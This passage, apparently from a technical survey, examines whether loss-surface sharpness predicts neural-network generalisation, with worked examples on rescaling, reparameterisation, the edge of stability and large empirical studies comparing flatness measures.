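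The same calculation shows that the gap can be much larger than the variance. With 1,000 examples, 100,000 weights, noise variance 1 and inputs that vary equally in all directions, the variance at fresh inputs is about $\sigma^2n/p=0.01$, the same as in the regression with ten weights. But this model fits every noisy label exactly, so its training loss is 0. Its test loss is about 0.505, which makes the gap about 50 times the variance. At a training input, the prediction equals the noisy label, so its variance is the full noise variance of 1, much as in Nikolaou's look-up classifier.

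To estimate the effect of label noise in deep networks, Arpit added random noise to a trained network's outputs, fine-tuned the network on these noisy targets and measured how much its predictions changed. Across seven levels of weight decay, the change measured on training inputs correctly identified the network least sensitive to label noise on test inputs, but the trace of $G$ did not.

Arpit trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) or label smoothing (training towards less confident labels). At first, test prediction variance and test loss fell together. Once the regularisation was strong enough to make the networks underfit, the variance kept falling but the test loss rose, because bias was growing and the variance does not include it.

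## What sharpness misses: rescaled weights, points that are not minima, and other minima

Different settings of a network's weights can produce the same function, and therefore the same test error, but differ enormously in sharpness. Even if everyone scaled the weights by the same convention, curvature would have a clear meaning only where the gradient is zero, and training seldom reaches such a point exactly. Curvature also describes only the region around one solution, and training on another sample may lead to a quite different one.

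### The same function with different curvature

Consider a network with two weights,

$$f(x)=w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1x)$$

where ReLU is a widely used unit that outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. We fit the network to a single example, $x=1$ with label $y=1$, using the loss $\tfrac12(y-f)^2$. Every pair of positive weights whose product is 1 fits the example exactly. At each of these minima,

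$$H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2&1\\1&w_1^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad\lambda_{\max}=w_1^2+w_2^2$$

The largest eigenvalue is 2 for the weights (1, 1) and 100.01 for the weights (10, 0.1). Yet the two networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same test error.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that deep ReLU networks have this problem in general. If a minimum has any curvature, we can make the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and trace as large as we like by multiplying one layer's weights by a suitable factor and dividing the next layer's weights by the same factor.

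Counting the sharp directions instead of taking the largest eigenvalue does not solve the problem. If the Hessian has $r$ non-zero eigenvalues and the smallest layer has $m$ weights, rescaling can push at least $r-m$ eigenvalues above any chosen level at once. Searching for the highest loss within a fixed distance does not help either. If rescaling shrinks one layer enough, a small step can set all its weights to zero, which turns the network into a constant function with a high loss. Dinh et al. could not show a similar failure for the version of Keskar et al.'s measure that searches a random subspace.

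Measuring flatness by the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum fails in the opposite way, because the volume is infinite for every minimum and so all of them come out equally flat. In the two-weight example, the region where $w_1w_2$ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 is a strip that narrows as $w_1$ grows but never ends. Its area between $w_1=1$ and $w_1=M$ is $0.2\ln M$, which grows without limit.

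Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count stays finite because it uses a box of tolerances, but rescaling the weights can change it. Suppose the first layer has 1,000 weights and the second has 10. Doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's doubles 1,000 tolerances and halves 10. This lowers the count by 990 bits without changing the function.

These results show that such weights exist, but not that training reaches them. With very small steps, gradient descent keeps $w_1^2-w_2^2$ constant in the two-weight example. A run that starts with equal positive weights ends at (1, 1), while a run that starts near (10, 0) ends near (10, 0.1), so the final sharpness depends on how unequal the two layers were at the start. If every network is initialised in the same balanced way, differences in sharpness may still reflect differences between the learned functions. Rescaling therefore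 does not refute the correlation that Keskar and colleagues observed. It shows that a network can generalise well even when its sharpness is high, and that comparing networks with different designs or initial weights requires a measure that rescaling does not affect.

Rescaling cannot bring the sharpness in this example below 2, which illustrates the lower bound in Vardhan and colleagues' theorems. Some common parameterisations remove this bound. Weight normalisation writes a unit's incoming weights as $w=s\,v/\|v\|$, so that $s$ sets their length and $v$ only their direction. Multiplying $v$ by 10 leaves the function unchanged but divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by 100. We can therefore make any solution, good or bad, look as flat as we like in these directions.

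### Measures that rescaling does not change

Most replies to this objection measure changes in the weights relative to their size. Kwon and colleagues introduced adaptive sharpness in 2021. In one version, each weight can change by at most a fixed percentage, and sharpness is the largest resulting rise in loss. If both weights in the example grow by 10%, their product rises from 1 to 1.21 and the loss rises by 0.022, whether they start at (1, 1) or (10, 0.1). Keskar and colleagues' box only partly scales with the weights, since it also lets tiny weights move by a fixed minimum amount, and it would still rate (10, 0.1) about nine times as sharp as (1, 1).

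Relative flatness, the measure that Han and colleagues use, is also the same for both pairs. Takeuchi's formula needs no such adjustment for the size of the weights, because rescaling them multiplies the entries of $H$ and $C$ by the same factors, which cancel in $\mathrm{tr}(H^{-1}C)$. The ratio $\mathrm{tr}(C)/\mathrm{tr}(F)$ is easier to compute, but it can change when the weights are rescaled because it adds up the rescaled terms before dividing.

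Removing one way of rewriting a network can leave others. Classifiers usually compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same vector to every class's weights raises all the scores equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, showed that this shift leaves the exact relative flatness of the last layer unchanged, but not the upper bound that Han and colleagues compute in its place. For one example, the bound is

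$$\|W\|^2\,\|h\|^2\,\big(1-\|p\|^2\big)$$

where $W$ contains the weights for all classes, $h$ is the vector of features and $p$ contains the predicted probabilities.

Suppose two classes have one weight each, 1 and −1, and the feature is 1. Adding 10 to both weights gives 11 and 9. The scores still differ by 2, so the probabilities are the same, but $\|W\|^2$ rises from 2 to 202 and the bound becomes 101 times as large. Subtracting the classes' average weight from each class's weight gives the smallest $\|W\|^2$ that any such shift can produce, so the bound no longer depends on the shift.

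This correction changes the measured value little in an ordinary network. In five networks trained on CIFAR-10, the uncorrected value was at first 10% to 12% higher than the corrected one, and weight decay then reduced the difference. The correction matters more when the measure is part of the training loss. Han and colleagues rewarded a high value, which training can produce by enlarging the part of the weights that all classes share, without affecting the predictions. Opazo used the uncorrected reward in another five CIFAR-10 runs and limited the corrected measure but not the shared part, whose norm grew past 1,000.

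Opazo did reproduce the harm to accuracy. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the reward scored 10.6 percentage points lower on average than matched networks without it, and they gained 11.9 points after Opazo removed the reward and made some scheduled changes to the optimiser. The reward therefore suppresses generalisation, but the experiment does not establish whether it does so by making the solution sharper. In another test, one network in each of five pairs had a shared component that kept its measured sharpness about 100 times as high as its partner's. In every pair, the two networks began to generalise at the same step.

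A more general solution is to measure curvature relative to changes in the network's predictions. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) uses $\mathrm{tr}(F^{-1}H)$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix and $H$ is the Hessian of the loss. At a minimum of the loss, any smooth reparameterisation of the weights transforms $F$ and $H$ in the same way, so the trace stays the same.

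This cancellation can also remove information about flatness. If $F=H$, the measure equals the number of weights, however sharp or flat the minimum is. In the two-weight example, $F$ and $H$ are equal but have no inverse, because the loss is flat along the curve $w_1w_2=1$. If we invert $F$ only in the direction that has curvature, the measure is 1 for both pairs of weights.

Ahmed and colleagues state that their bound on the generalisation gap favours flat minima, but their sharpness measure is in its denominator, so the bound falls as sharpness rises. Their argument that SGD prefers minima with low Fisher-based sharpness is also incomplete. As they acknowledge, their local calculation gives each minimum a probability that depends only on $H$, and they introduce $F$ by multiplying and dividing by the same quantity.

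In practice they keep only the diagonals of the two matrices and add a small constant to each diagonal entry of $F$ to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. The constant by itself breaks the invariance. In the two-weight example, the diagonal version without a constant is 2 for both pairs, but with a constant of 0.01 it is 1.98 for (1, 1) and 1.50 for (10, 0.1). In their comparison of batch sizes, the measure was always about 430 to 500 times the trace of the Hessian, and both ranked the runs in the same order.

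### Curvature where the gradient is not zero

Rescaling a weight is a linear change of coordinates. Now suppose that the old weights are any smooth function of new ones, $\theta=g(\varphi)$. Let $A$ be the matrix of first derivatives of $g$. The Hessian in the new coordinates is then

$$H_\varphi=A^\top H_\theta A+\sum_k\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}\,\nabla^2g_k$$

Dinh and colleagues use this rule to show how a change of coordinates can turn sharp minima into flat ones. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the sum in the rule is zero too. A change of coordinates can then alter the size of the curvature but cannot make positive curvature negative. Where the gradient is not zero, some changes of coordinates can also reverse the sign.

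Take the loss $L=\tfrac12\theta^2$ at $\theta=1$, where both the slope and the curvature are 1. Now write $\theta=1+\varphi-\varphi^2$, so that $\varphi=0$ is the same point. There $d\theta/d\varphi=1$ and $d^2\theta/d\varphi^2=-2$, and the curvature becomes

$$1\times1^2+1\times(-2)=-1$$

The loss curves upwards in one coordinate and downwards in the other, though the model and its predictions are the same.

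For this loss, the effect shrinks as we approach the minimum. At $\theta=0.01$, the same kind of change reduces the curvature only from 1 to 0.98. The effect depends on the size of the gradient relative to the curvature, so one should check this ratio before comparing Hessians.

When the gradient is not small, curvature also accounts for little of the change in loss after a small step. Moving from $\theta=1$ to $\theta=1.1$ raises the loss by 0.105. The slope contributes 0.1 of this and the curvature only 0.005.

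### Training that does not settle at a minimum

Early stopping ends training when the loss on held-out data stops improving, usually while the training loss is still falling and its gradient is not zero. *Can Stability Be Detrimental?* (Wang and Roberts, 2024) describes earlier work by Cohen and colleagues, who found that sharpness tends to keep rising during gradient descent as long as training is stable. A network stopped early may therefore look flat only because it has trained for less time.

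A constant learning rate causes a different problem, because the noise in the mini-batch gradients keeps moving the weights. For one weight with curvature $a$, learning rate $\eta$ and mini-batch gradient variance $s$, the long-run variance of the weight around the minimum is

$$\frac{\eta s}{a(2-\eta a)}$$

With $a=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and $s=1$, the variance is 0.053, so a typical checkpoint is about 0.23 from the minimum and its gradient is about the same size. Averaging the weights over many steps, or lowering the learning rate towards zero, brings them closer to the minimum.

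A network can generalise better at a point near a minimum than at the minimum itself. In *Asymmetric Valleys* (2019), He, Huang and Yuan found directions in which the loss rises steeply on one side of a trained solution and gently on the other. Along one such direction in a 110-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the slopes differed by a factor of 15. They proved that if the test loss is the training loss shifted randomly to either side, a point somewhat towards the gentle side has a lower expected test loss than the exact minimum.

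For example, suppose the training loss is $w$ for positive $w$ and $-10w$ for negative $w$, and the test loss is the same curve shifted by 0.1 to the left or right with equal probability. At $w=0$, the test loss is either 0.1 or 1, which averages 0.55. At $w=0.1$, it is either 0.2 or 0, which averages 0.1, even though the training loss is higher there. A Hessian cannot show this advantage because it describes a parabola, which rises equally on both sides.

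He et al. used the same network to test the assumption that the test loss is a shifted copy of the training loss. They first moved the two curves vertically so that their lowest values matched. Shifting the test loss by 0.4 along one direction then reduced the largest gap between the curves from 0.22 to 0.03. They also showed that SGD spends more steps on the gentle side, where the gradients are smaller, so averaging the weights during training tends to produce a point on that side.

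Large learning rates can determine the sharpness. Gradient descent on a parabola with curvature $a$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta a$ at each step, so it converges only if $a<2/\eta$. Cohen and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rises to about $2/\eta$ and then stays at or slightly above it, while the training loss keeps falling, though unevenly. They called this regime the *edge of stability*.

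Wang and Roberts study a two-weight loss, $L=(w_1w_2)^2$, that shows how training can recover from too high a learning rate. The minima lie along the floor of a valley at $w_1=0$, where the curvature across the valley is $2w_2^2$. At $w_2=10$, the curvature is 200, so the highest stable learning rate is 0.01. If training starts there with $w_1=-0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.011, the first step multiplies $w_1$ by −1.2. At first, $w_1$ jumps from one side of the valley to the other and lands a little further out each time. The jumps also pull $w_2$ towards zero, because the gradient with respect to $w_2$ is $2w_1^2w_2$. They begin to shrink once the curvature has fallen below 2/0.011, or about 182.

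At the edge of stability, two networks trained with the same learning rate have about the same sharpness, even if they generalise differently. If their learning rates differ, their sharpness differs largely for that reason. In experiments in 2024, Wang and Roberts found that high learning rates improved generalisation only when they exceeded the stability threshold. They also found that the rotation of the Hessian's eigenvectors during unstable periods sometimes predicted generalisation better than sharpness did.

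These results mostly concern gradient descent on the full training set. Ahmed and colleagues (2026) used SGD with batches of 128 on CIFAR-10 and found that their Fisher-based measure of sharpness fell twelvefold as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.1. But test accuracy rose from 72% to 81% at a learning rate of 0.01, then fell to 61% at 0.1.

### Losses without a minimum

With cross-entropy, a network may have no minimum to reach. If some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly, we can usually lower the loss further by enlarging the scores, which raises the network's confidence. The simplest case has a single weight and one example of the positive class with $x=1$:

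$$L(w)=\log(1+e^{-w})$$

The loss approaches but never reaches zero as $w$ grows. The curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p=1/(1+e^{-w})$ is the predicted probability of the correct class.

| Weight | Probability of the correct class | Slope | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.119 | 0.105 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The classifier makes the same decision at both weights, but the curvature is about 2,300 times lower at $w=10$. Training for longer therefore makes the solution look flatter without changing any classifications. The two weights give different probabilities, so the test loss can change even though the error rate does not.

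A small gradient does not make the curvature independent of the coordinates here, because the slope and the curvature shrink together. At $w=10$, substituting $w=10+\varphi+\varphi^2$ changes the curvature from 0.000045 to −0.000045. The sign also reversed at $\theta=1$ on the parabola, where the gradient was more than 20,000 times larger.

Weight decay restores a minimum, which lies at about $w=3.36$ when $\lambda=0.01$. The curvature there depends on $\lambda$, so comparing the sharpness of networks trained with different amounts of weight decay partly measures the difference in $\lambda$.

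Conflicting labels also create a finite minimum, because high confidence increases the loss on the examples that contradict it. Opazo uses three examples with the same input, $x=1$, two in class 1 and one in class 0. The best model gives class 1 a probability of 2/3. The average gradient is then zero, but the gradient on each example is not.

A published formula guarantees how far an input can change before its loss rises too much, but it uses only curvature and omits the slope. Reducing the input of a class 1 example from 1 to 0.99 raises its loss by 0.00232, more than 210 times the rise of 0.000011 that the formula allows for. Opazo also measured the omitted slope term in five networks trained on CIFAR-10. When the features moved by a thousandth of their length in the direction of steepest increase, the slope term was typically about 11 times the curvature term.

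### Measuring the loss at a finite distance

We can measure sharpness without the Hessian, by changing the weights by a fixed amount and measuring how much the loss changes. This doesn't require the weights to be at a minimum, but the result depends on which weight changes we choose.

Away from a minimum, worst-case sharpness includes the slope of the loss as well as its curvature. For $L=\tfrac12\theta^2$ at $\theta=1$, changing $\theta$ by up to 0.1 raises the loss by at most 0.105, almost all of it because of the slope. Averaging over changes in opposite directions cancels the slope. The loss is 0.605 at $\theta=1.1$ and 0.405 at $\theta=0.9$, which averages 0.505, or 0.005 above the starting loss of 0.5. Expected sharpness, as in Neyshabur and colleagues' bound, therefore measures curvature at such points better than worst-case sharpness does.

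Expected sharpness still depends on the choice of coordinates. In the coordinate $\varphi$, changes of 0.1 and −0.1 lead to $\theta=1.09$ and $\theta=0.89$. The average loss at these two points is 0.495, which is lower than the starting loss, so the expected sharpness is negative. Both results are correct, because they describe different random changes to the same model. Anyone measuring sharpness this way therefore needs a reason for choosing one kind of noise over another.

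PAC-Bayes bounds can handle this because the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions of weights does not depend on the coordinates. If we carry both the noise and the prior over to the new coordinates, the bound stays the same. It changes only if we choose fresh noise with equal variance in every new coordinate, and the new bound is still valid.

Confidence also affects sharpness when it is measured with finite weight changes. In the cross-entropy example, changing the weight by 1 raises the loss by 0.054 at $w=2$ and by 0.000025 at $w=10$, averaged over the two directions.

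Another possibility is to use only first derivatives, which change with the coordinates without producing an extra term. In 2022, Jang, Lee and colleagues, in *A Reparametrization-Invariant Sharpness Measure Based on Information Geometry*, proposed the measure

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla\ell_i^\top F^{\dagger}\,\nabla\ell_i$$

where $F^\dagger$ is the inverse of $F$ in the directions where $F$ is not zero. Its value is the same in any smooth coordinates, and the network need not be at a minimum. Several measures that survive rescaling, including relative flatness, lack this property, and their values changed when Jang and colleagues applied non-linear changes of coordinates.

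The new measure contains no second derivatives of the loss, so it is not sharpness in the ordinary sense. At a minimum it equals $\mathrm{tr}(F^\dagger C)$, which is Takeuchi's formula with $F$ in place of $H$ and without the factor $1/n$. The measure that most completely avoids the coordinate problems therefore includes the differences between examples. It still depends on confidence, since in the cross-entropy example it equals $e^{-w}$, which falls from 0.135 at $w=2$ to 0.000045 at $w=10$.

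### When a new training set leads to another minimum

All these measures describe one trained solution, or at most a small region around it. They cannot show that a different training sample would have led somewhere else. Suppose the prediction at some fresh input is a single weight $w$, and the training loss is

$$L(w)=k\big[(w^2-1)^2+0.1\,s\,w\big]$$

where $s$ is 1 for half of all training sets and −1 for the rest. There are two valleys, near $w=1$ and $w=-1$, and the training set determines which is slightly deeper. Gradient descent from $w=0$ ends at about −1.01 if $s=1$ and at about 1.01 if $s=-1$.

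The curvature at both minima is about $8k$, so we can make it as low as we like by reducing $k$. Reducing $k$ does not move the minima, so the training-set variance of the prediction stays at about 1.02. The formula $H^{-1}CH^{-1}$ for the spread of the weights gives a variance of only 0.00016. This is correct if every run ends in the same valley, but more than 6,000 times too small if training can end in either.

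In a real network, two distant settings of the weights may differ only in the order of the hidden units, and so compute the same function. He et al. also point to evidence that the solutions from large-batch and small-batch training lie on a path along which the loss has no bumps. In that case, what looks like one sharp minimum and one flat minimum may be two places in the same valley. Distance between weights is therefore a poor guide to variability, and comparing predictions is safer.

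Lan and colleagues constructed an experiment in which the deeper and broader of two minima is the wrong one. Their model has only two weights, and the population is 30 loss functions. Each function has a minimum at (7, 7) and a second minimum, or sometimes a maximum, at one of eight other points. The heights and widths of these minima and maxima are random. A training set is 30 functions drawn from the population with replacement, so it repeats some functions and on average misses about 11. When repeated functions have their second minimum at the same point, the average training loss can have a deep minimum there that the population's average loss lacks.

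The illustrated training set has such a spurious minimum at (7, 1). It is deeper and broader than the one at (7, 7), and the gradients around it are smaller, so we would choose it based on either training loss or flatness. Yet SGD converges to (7, 7), where the functions agree and the covariance of their gradients is lower.

Lan and colleagues compared three algorithms on ten training sets, starting from 100 points in each case. The mean test loss was 5.33 for SGD, 13.99 for gradient descent on the full training set and about 11 for full gradient descent with added random noise. The random noise thus helped only a little. SGD's noise helped more because it is strongest where the sampled functions disagree.

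In a further experiment, they tracked how much the trained weights vary when one function in the training set changes. The generalisation gap and this variability fell at the same time, and algorithms that ended with less variability also had smaller gaps.

The experiment proves that a broad, deep minimum can be an accident of the sample, but it does not show how often this happens in deep networks. It uses only two weights, and every function in the population has a minimum at the right place by design. SGD does not always find that minimum. Lan and colleagues show a starting point from which SGD generalises badly unless they add their mini-batch penalty to the loss.

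### What retraining avoids and what it costs

Training-set variance avoids the problems of rescaling, non-zero gradients and other minima because it compares the predictions of retrained networks. Rescaling the weights after training without changing the predictions does not affect the variance. Training need not end at a minimum, and if retraining leads to a different minimum, the variance includes the full change in predictions.

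Expressing the weights in different coordinates *before* training can change the variance, because gradient descent then takes different steps and may learn a different function. The training procedure has changed, so the measure should respond. Dinh and colleagues point out that a network's sensitivity to small changes in its input, another property of the learned function, depends on how the input is represented. Training-set variance avoids this problem because it compares outputs at the same input. The variance of predicted probabilities still depends on confidence, but disagreement between predicted classes does not.

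Training-set variance describes a training procedure rather than a single network, so we cannot use it to check whether a particular checkpoint is an unlucky one. Sharpness can in principle be used for this, and it can also guide a training step, as in sharpness-aware minimisation. Estimating the variance also takes more training runs when the alternative minimum is rare. Suppose that 5% of training sets lead to a prediction of −1 and the rest to a prediction of 1. The true variance is 0.19, but there is a 60% chance that ten retrained networks all predict 1, which gives an estimate of zero. We would have to train 45 networks to have a 90% chance of seeing the other prediction at least once.

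## Does sharpness track generalisation across many trained networks?

Keskar and colleagues compared two batch sizes on six networks, so their results do not show whether sharpness also tracks generalisation when other parts of training change. Since 2019, researchers have measured sharpness in hundreds or thousands of networks at a time. Sharpness is often useful for ranking convolutional networks by generalisation when they share an architecture, training set, optimiser and data augmentation policy. When these differ, the ranking is often no better than chance, and sometimes it is reversed, with sharper networks generalising better.

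### Scoring a ranking

Most of the surveys use Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. We take every pair of networks and check whether the sharper one also has the larger generalisation gap. Then

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs that agree}-\text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

$\tau$ is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. Without ties, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means 70% of pairs are in the right order.

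Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. They chose three values for each of seven settings (batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser) and trained every combination on CIFAR-10, giving $3^7=2{,}187$ networks. The rest were repeat runs and networks trained on SVHN. They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy reached 0.01, so that differences in training loss would not help predict the generalisation gap.

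A single $\tau$ over all these networks can make a poor measure look good. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth, and randomly among networks of equal depth, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore added a second score, $\Psi$. They computed $\tau$ within each group of three networks that differed in only one setting, averaged over the groups for that setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. The depth measure's $\Psi$ is only 0.11.

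| Measure | $\tau$ over all networks | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness combined with the weight norm | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Average-case sharpness combined with the weight norm | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Average-case sharpness, relative to the size of each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
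| Bound based on how much each layer can stretch its input | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The best version of sharpness did well by $\Psi$, scoring about the same as someone who knew each network's true gap to within about 2 points. Its average $\tau$ was 0.82 for changes in depth and 0.76 for learning rate, but only 0.27 for width and 0.15 for dropout.

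Jiang and colleagues also tested how much a sharpness measure adds to knowing how two networks were trained. They fixed up to two of the training settings and calculated how much the measure reduced the remaining uncertainty about which network had the larger generalisation gap. For the least favourable choice of settings, the best sharpness measure removed 5.4% of the uncertainty, while the true gap with 2 points of noise added removed 16.4%. Much of the correlation between sharpness and generalisation could therefore arise because a setting such as the learning rate affects both.

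### The choice of networks to compare

The sign of $\tau$ can depend on whether networks trained in different ways are compared with each other. Suppose two networks trained without augmentation have sharpness 1 and 2 and generalisation gaps of 20 and 22 points, and two trained with it have sharpness 5 and 6 and gaps of 8 and 10 points. In each group, the flatter network generalises better, so $\tau$ is 1. In all four pairs that span the groups, the sharper network generalises better, so $\tau$ over all six pairs is (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33.

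A measure that predicts well on average can still fail completely in some tests. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) tested 24 of the measures on new CIFAR-10 and SVHN networks. Each test compared two training set-ups that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, with ten seeds for each. Every measure had at least one test in which it was wrong for every pair of seeds. One flatness measure was good at predicting the effect of going from three layers to four but always failed to predict the effect of going from four to five.

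This is a severe standard, since a measure that succeeded in 99% of the tests would still fail it. But Dziugaite and colleagues also found a problem with averaging. Of 4,000 tests that changed the width, only 328 showed a difference in generalisation larger than the noise between seeds, so a survey's average over all such tests partly reflects how well a measure predicts random differences.

### Large models and shifted data

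The early surveys used small convolutional networks. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, studied transformers, the architecture behind most large models. They mainly used adaptive sharpness, which limits each weight's change to a percentage of its size, and compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. They looked for either a strong correlation between sharpness and test error or good generalisation among the flattest networks.

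Among 56 image classifiers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, test error ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, but its correlation with sharpness was close to zero or negative. The study also examined 50 copies of the language model BERT, which other researchers had fine-tuned with different seeds to judge whether one sentence implies another. On one set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts, the copies' error rates ranged from 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

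The results were worse still for 72 versions of CLIP, a model first trained on a very large set of captioned images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, the flatter versions consistently made more errors on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs. The learning rate may explain this, because a high rate tends to produce a flatter solution but also changes more of what CLIP had learned from its larger and more varied data. Those original features work better on unfamiliar kinds of picture. When a network trains from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation, so the same link between learning rate and sharpness makes flatness look helpful.

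The ImageNet models were also larger than those in the early surveys and had not fully fitted their training data, which may also have affected the results. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 residual networks and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among residual networks with the same augmentation and the same use of mixup (training on blends of two images), flatter ones generalised better, and the correlation was strong. Across all the residual networks, the correlation was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those with the same augmentation and mixup settings.

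A simple model suggests why no single definition of sharpness works everywhere. Let the prediction be $\sum_i u_iv_ix_i$, so that the function depends only on the products $\beta_i=u_iv_i$. With a suitable scaling of the weight changes, Andriushchenko and colleagues derive

$$\text{average-case sharpness}=\sum_i|\beta_i|,\qquad\text{worst-case sharpness}=\max_i|\beta_i|$$

If one solution has $\beta=(1,0,0,0)$ and another has $\beta=(0.4,0.4,0.4,0.4)$, the average-case values are 1 and 1.6, while the worst-case values are 1 and 0.4. The first solution is therefore flatter under the average-case definition, and the second is flatter under the worst-case definition. The average-case definition favours the better solution if the label depends on only a few inputs, and the worst-case definition does if the label depends a little on all of them. The derivation assumes that inputs vary equally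 in every direction, which is impossible with fewer examples than inputs. The average-case formula was still a good approximation in simulations where only 20 of 200 inputs affected the label, and its correlation with test loss was about 0.8.

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) reached a similar conclusion for two-layer networks in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. They proved that flatness guarantees generalisation for some combinations of data and architecture, but found that some of the flattest solutions generalise badly for others. Algorithms that minimise sharpness also failed in some of these bad cases but still found solutions that generalise in the rest, so something besides low sharpness must explain their success there.

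More recent measures may do better among networks of the same architecture. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) introduces a measure based on the Rényi entropy, which describes how evenly a quantity is spread, and reports a strong correlation with the generalisation gap. The tests covered residual networks and a vision transformer, trained with different learning rates, optimisers and amounts of weight decay, but did not compare networks of different architectures.

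### Regularised networks that end sharper

Augmentation and other regularisation techniques provide the clearest reversals. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained networks from ten seeds under six conditions. For each seed, all six conditions shared the same initial weights and data order. The table gives their averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Relative flatness is the measure Han and colleagues use, and a high value means a sharp solution. Disagreement is measured between networks that differ only in their seeds.

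| Regularisation | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap (points) | Disagreement | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.0% | 28.1 | 28.2% | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 27.9 | 28.1% | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 20.6 | 16.8% | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 19.8 | 16.2% | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 10.4 | 12.1% | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 6.9 | 6.9% | 4,971 |

In all 15 pairs of rows, the sharper networks have the higher accuracy, although the difference between no regularisation and weight decay alone is too small to be meaningful. Even SAM raised sharpness by this measure in all three comparisons. Disagreement, however, ranks the six conditions correctly.

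Disagreement tracked generalisation less well on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Augmentation barely changed test accuracy (50.3% without it, 50.8% with it) and cut the generalisation gap from 50 points to 20, but disagreement rose from 38.5% to 54.4%. The augmented networks classified only about 71% of their training images correctly, so they were far from the fully trained networks in which disagreement usually matches test error. TinyImageNet was also an exception to the pattern for sharpness, because SAM alone made the networks both flatter and more accurate.

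Differences in confidence may explain part of the large rise in sharpness on CIFAR-10. The networks classified nearly every training image correctly without regularisation, and about 98% of them with augmentation and SAM. The value of relative flatness falls as confidence rises, so a network that has memorised its training images can look very flat. The comparison therefore shows that this measure is misleading when regularisation differs, but it does not show that a sharper minimum causes better generalisation.

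Mason-Williams and colleagues instead argue that sharpness reflects how precisely the weights must be set to represent the learned function. In their experiment, small networks classified points from two concentric circles, one for each class. As they moved the circles closer, the networks still classified every test point correctly, but their sharpness rose. A narrower space between the classes leaves less room for the boundary to move when the weights change. Differences in sharpness between datasets can therefore reflect how close the classes are, even when the networks generalise equally well.

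Among networks trained without regularisation, the flatter ones still tended to have smaller generalisation gaps across different learning rates and batch sizes. Networks trained with both augmentation and SAM showed no such tendency.

### Different optimisers

In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) tested the flat-minimum hypothesis on Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that treats each layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the size of the update across the matrix's directions. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with Muon, SGD and Adam, tuning each optimiser's settings first and then running it 64 times.

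With a constant learning rate, adaptive sharpness correlated with the generalisation gap within every optimiser. The linear correlations (not Kendall's $\tau$) ranged from 0.45 to 0.69, so sharpness accounted for 20% to 48% of the variation in the gap. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian correlated less strongly, at 0.27 to 0.49.

Comparisons between optimisers gave a different picture:

| Learning rate | Optimiser | Validation accuracy | Gap (points) | Adaptive sharpness (× 100) |
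|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Muon | 90% | 7 | 0.82 |
| Constant | SGD | 80% | 7 | 2.06 |
| Constant | Adam | 87% | 4 | 1.93 |
| Falling | Muon | 94% | 6 | 0.71 |
| Falling | SGD | 92% | 6 | 0.32 |
| Falling | Adam | 92% | 7 | 0.56 |

Muon had the highest accuracy with both constant and falling learning rates, although its solutions were the flattest with a constant rate and the sharpest with a falling one. At a constant rate, SGD's solutions were 2.5 times as sharp as Muon's, yet the two had the same average generalisation gap.

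When the learning rate fell during training, as is usual in practice, the correlation within each optimiser disappeared too. This is weaker evidence against sharpness than it seems, because the generalisation gap then varied little between runs. Its standard deviation across SGD runs was 0.3 points, compared with 5.1 at a constant learning rate. The positive results also need care, because noise keeps the weights moving when the learning rate stays constant. A run that happens to end far from a minimum may have both a high measured sharpness and an unusual gap.

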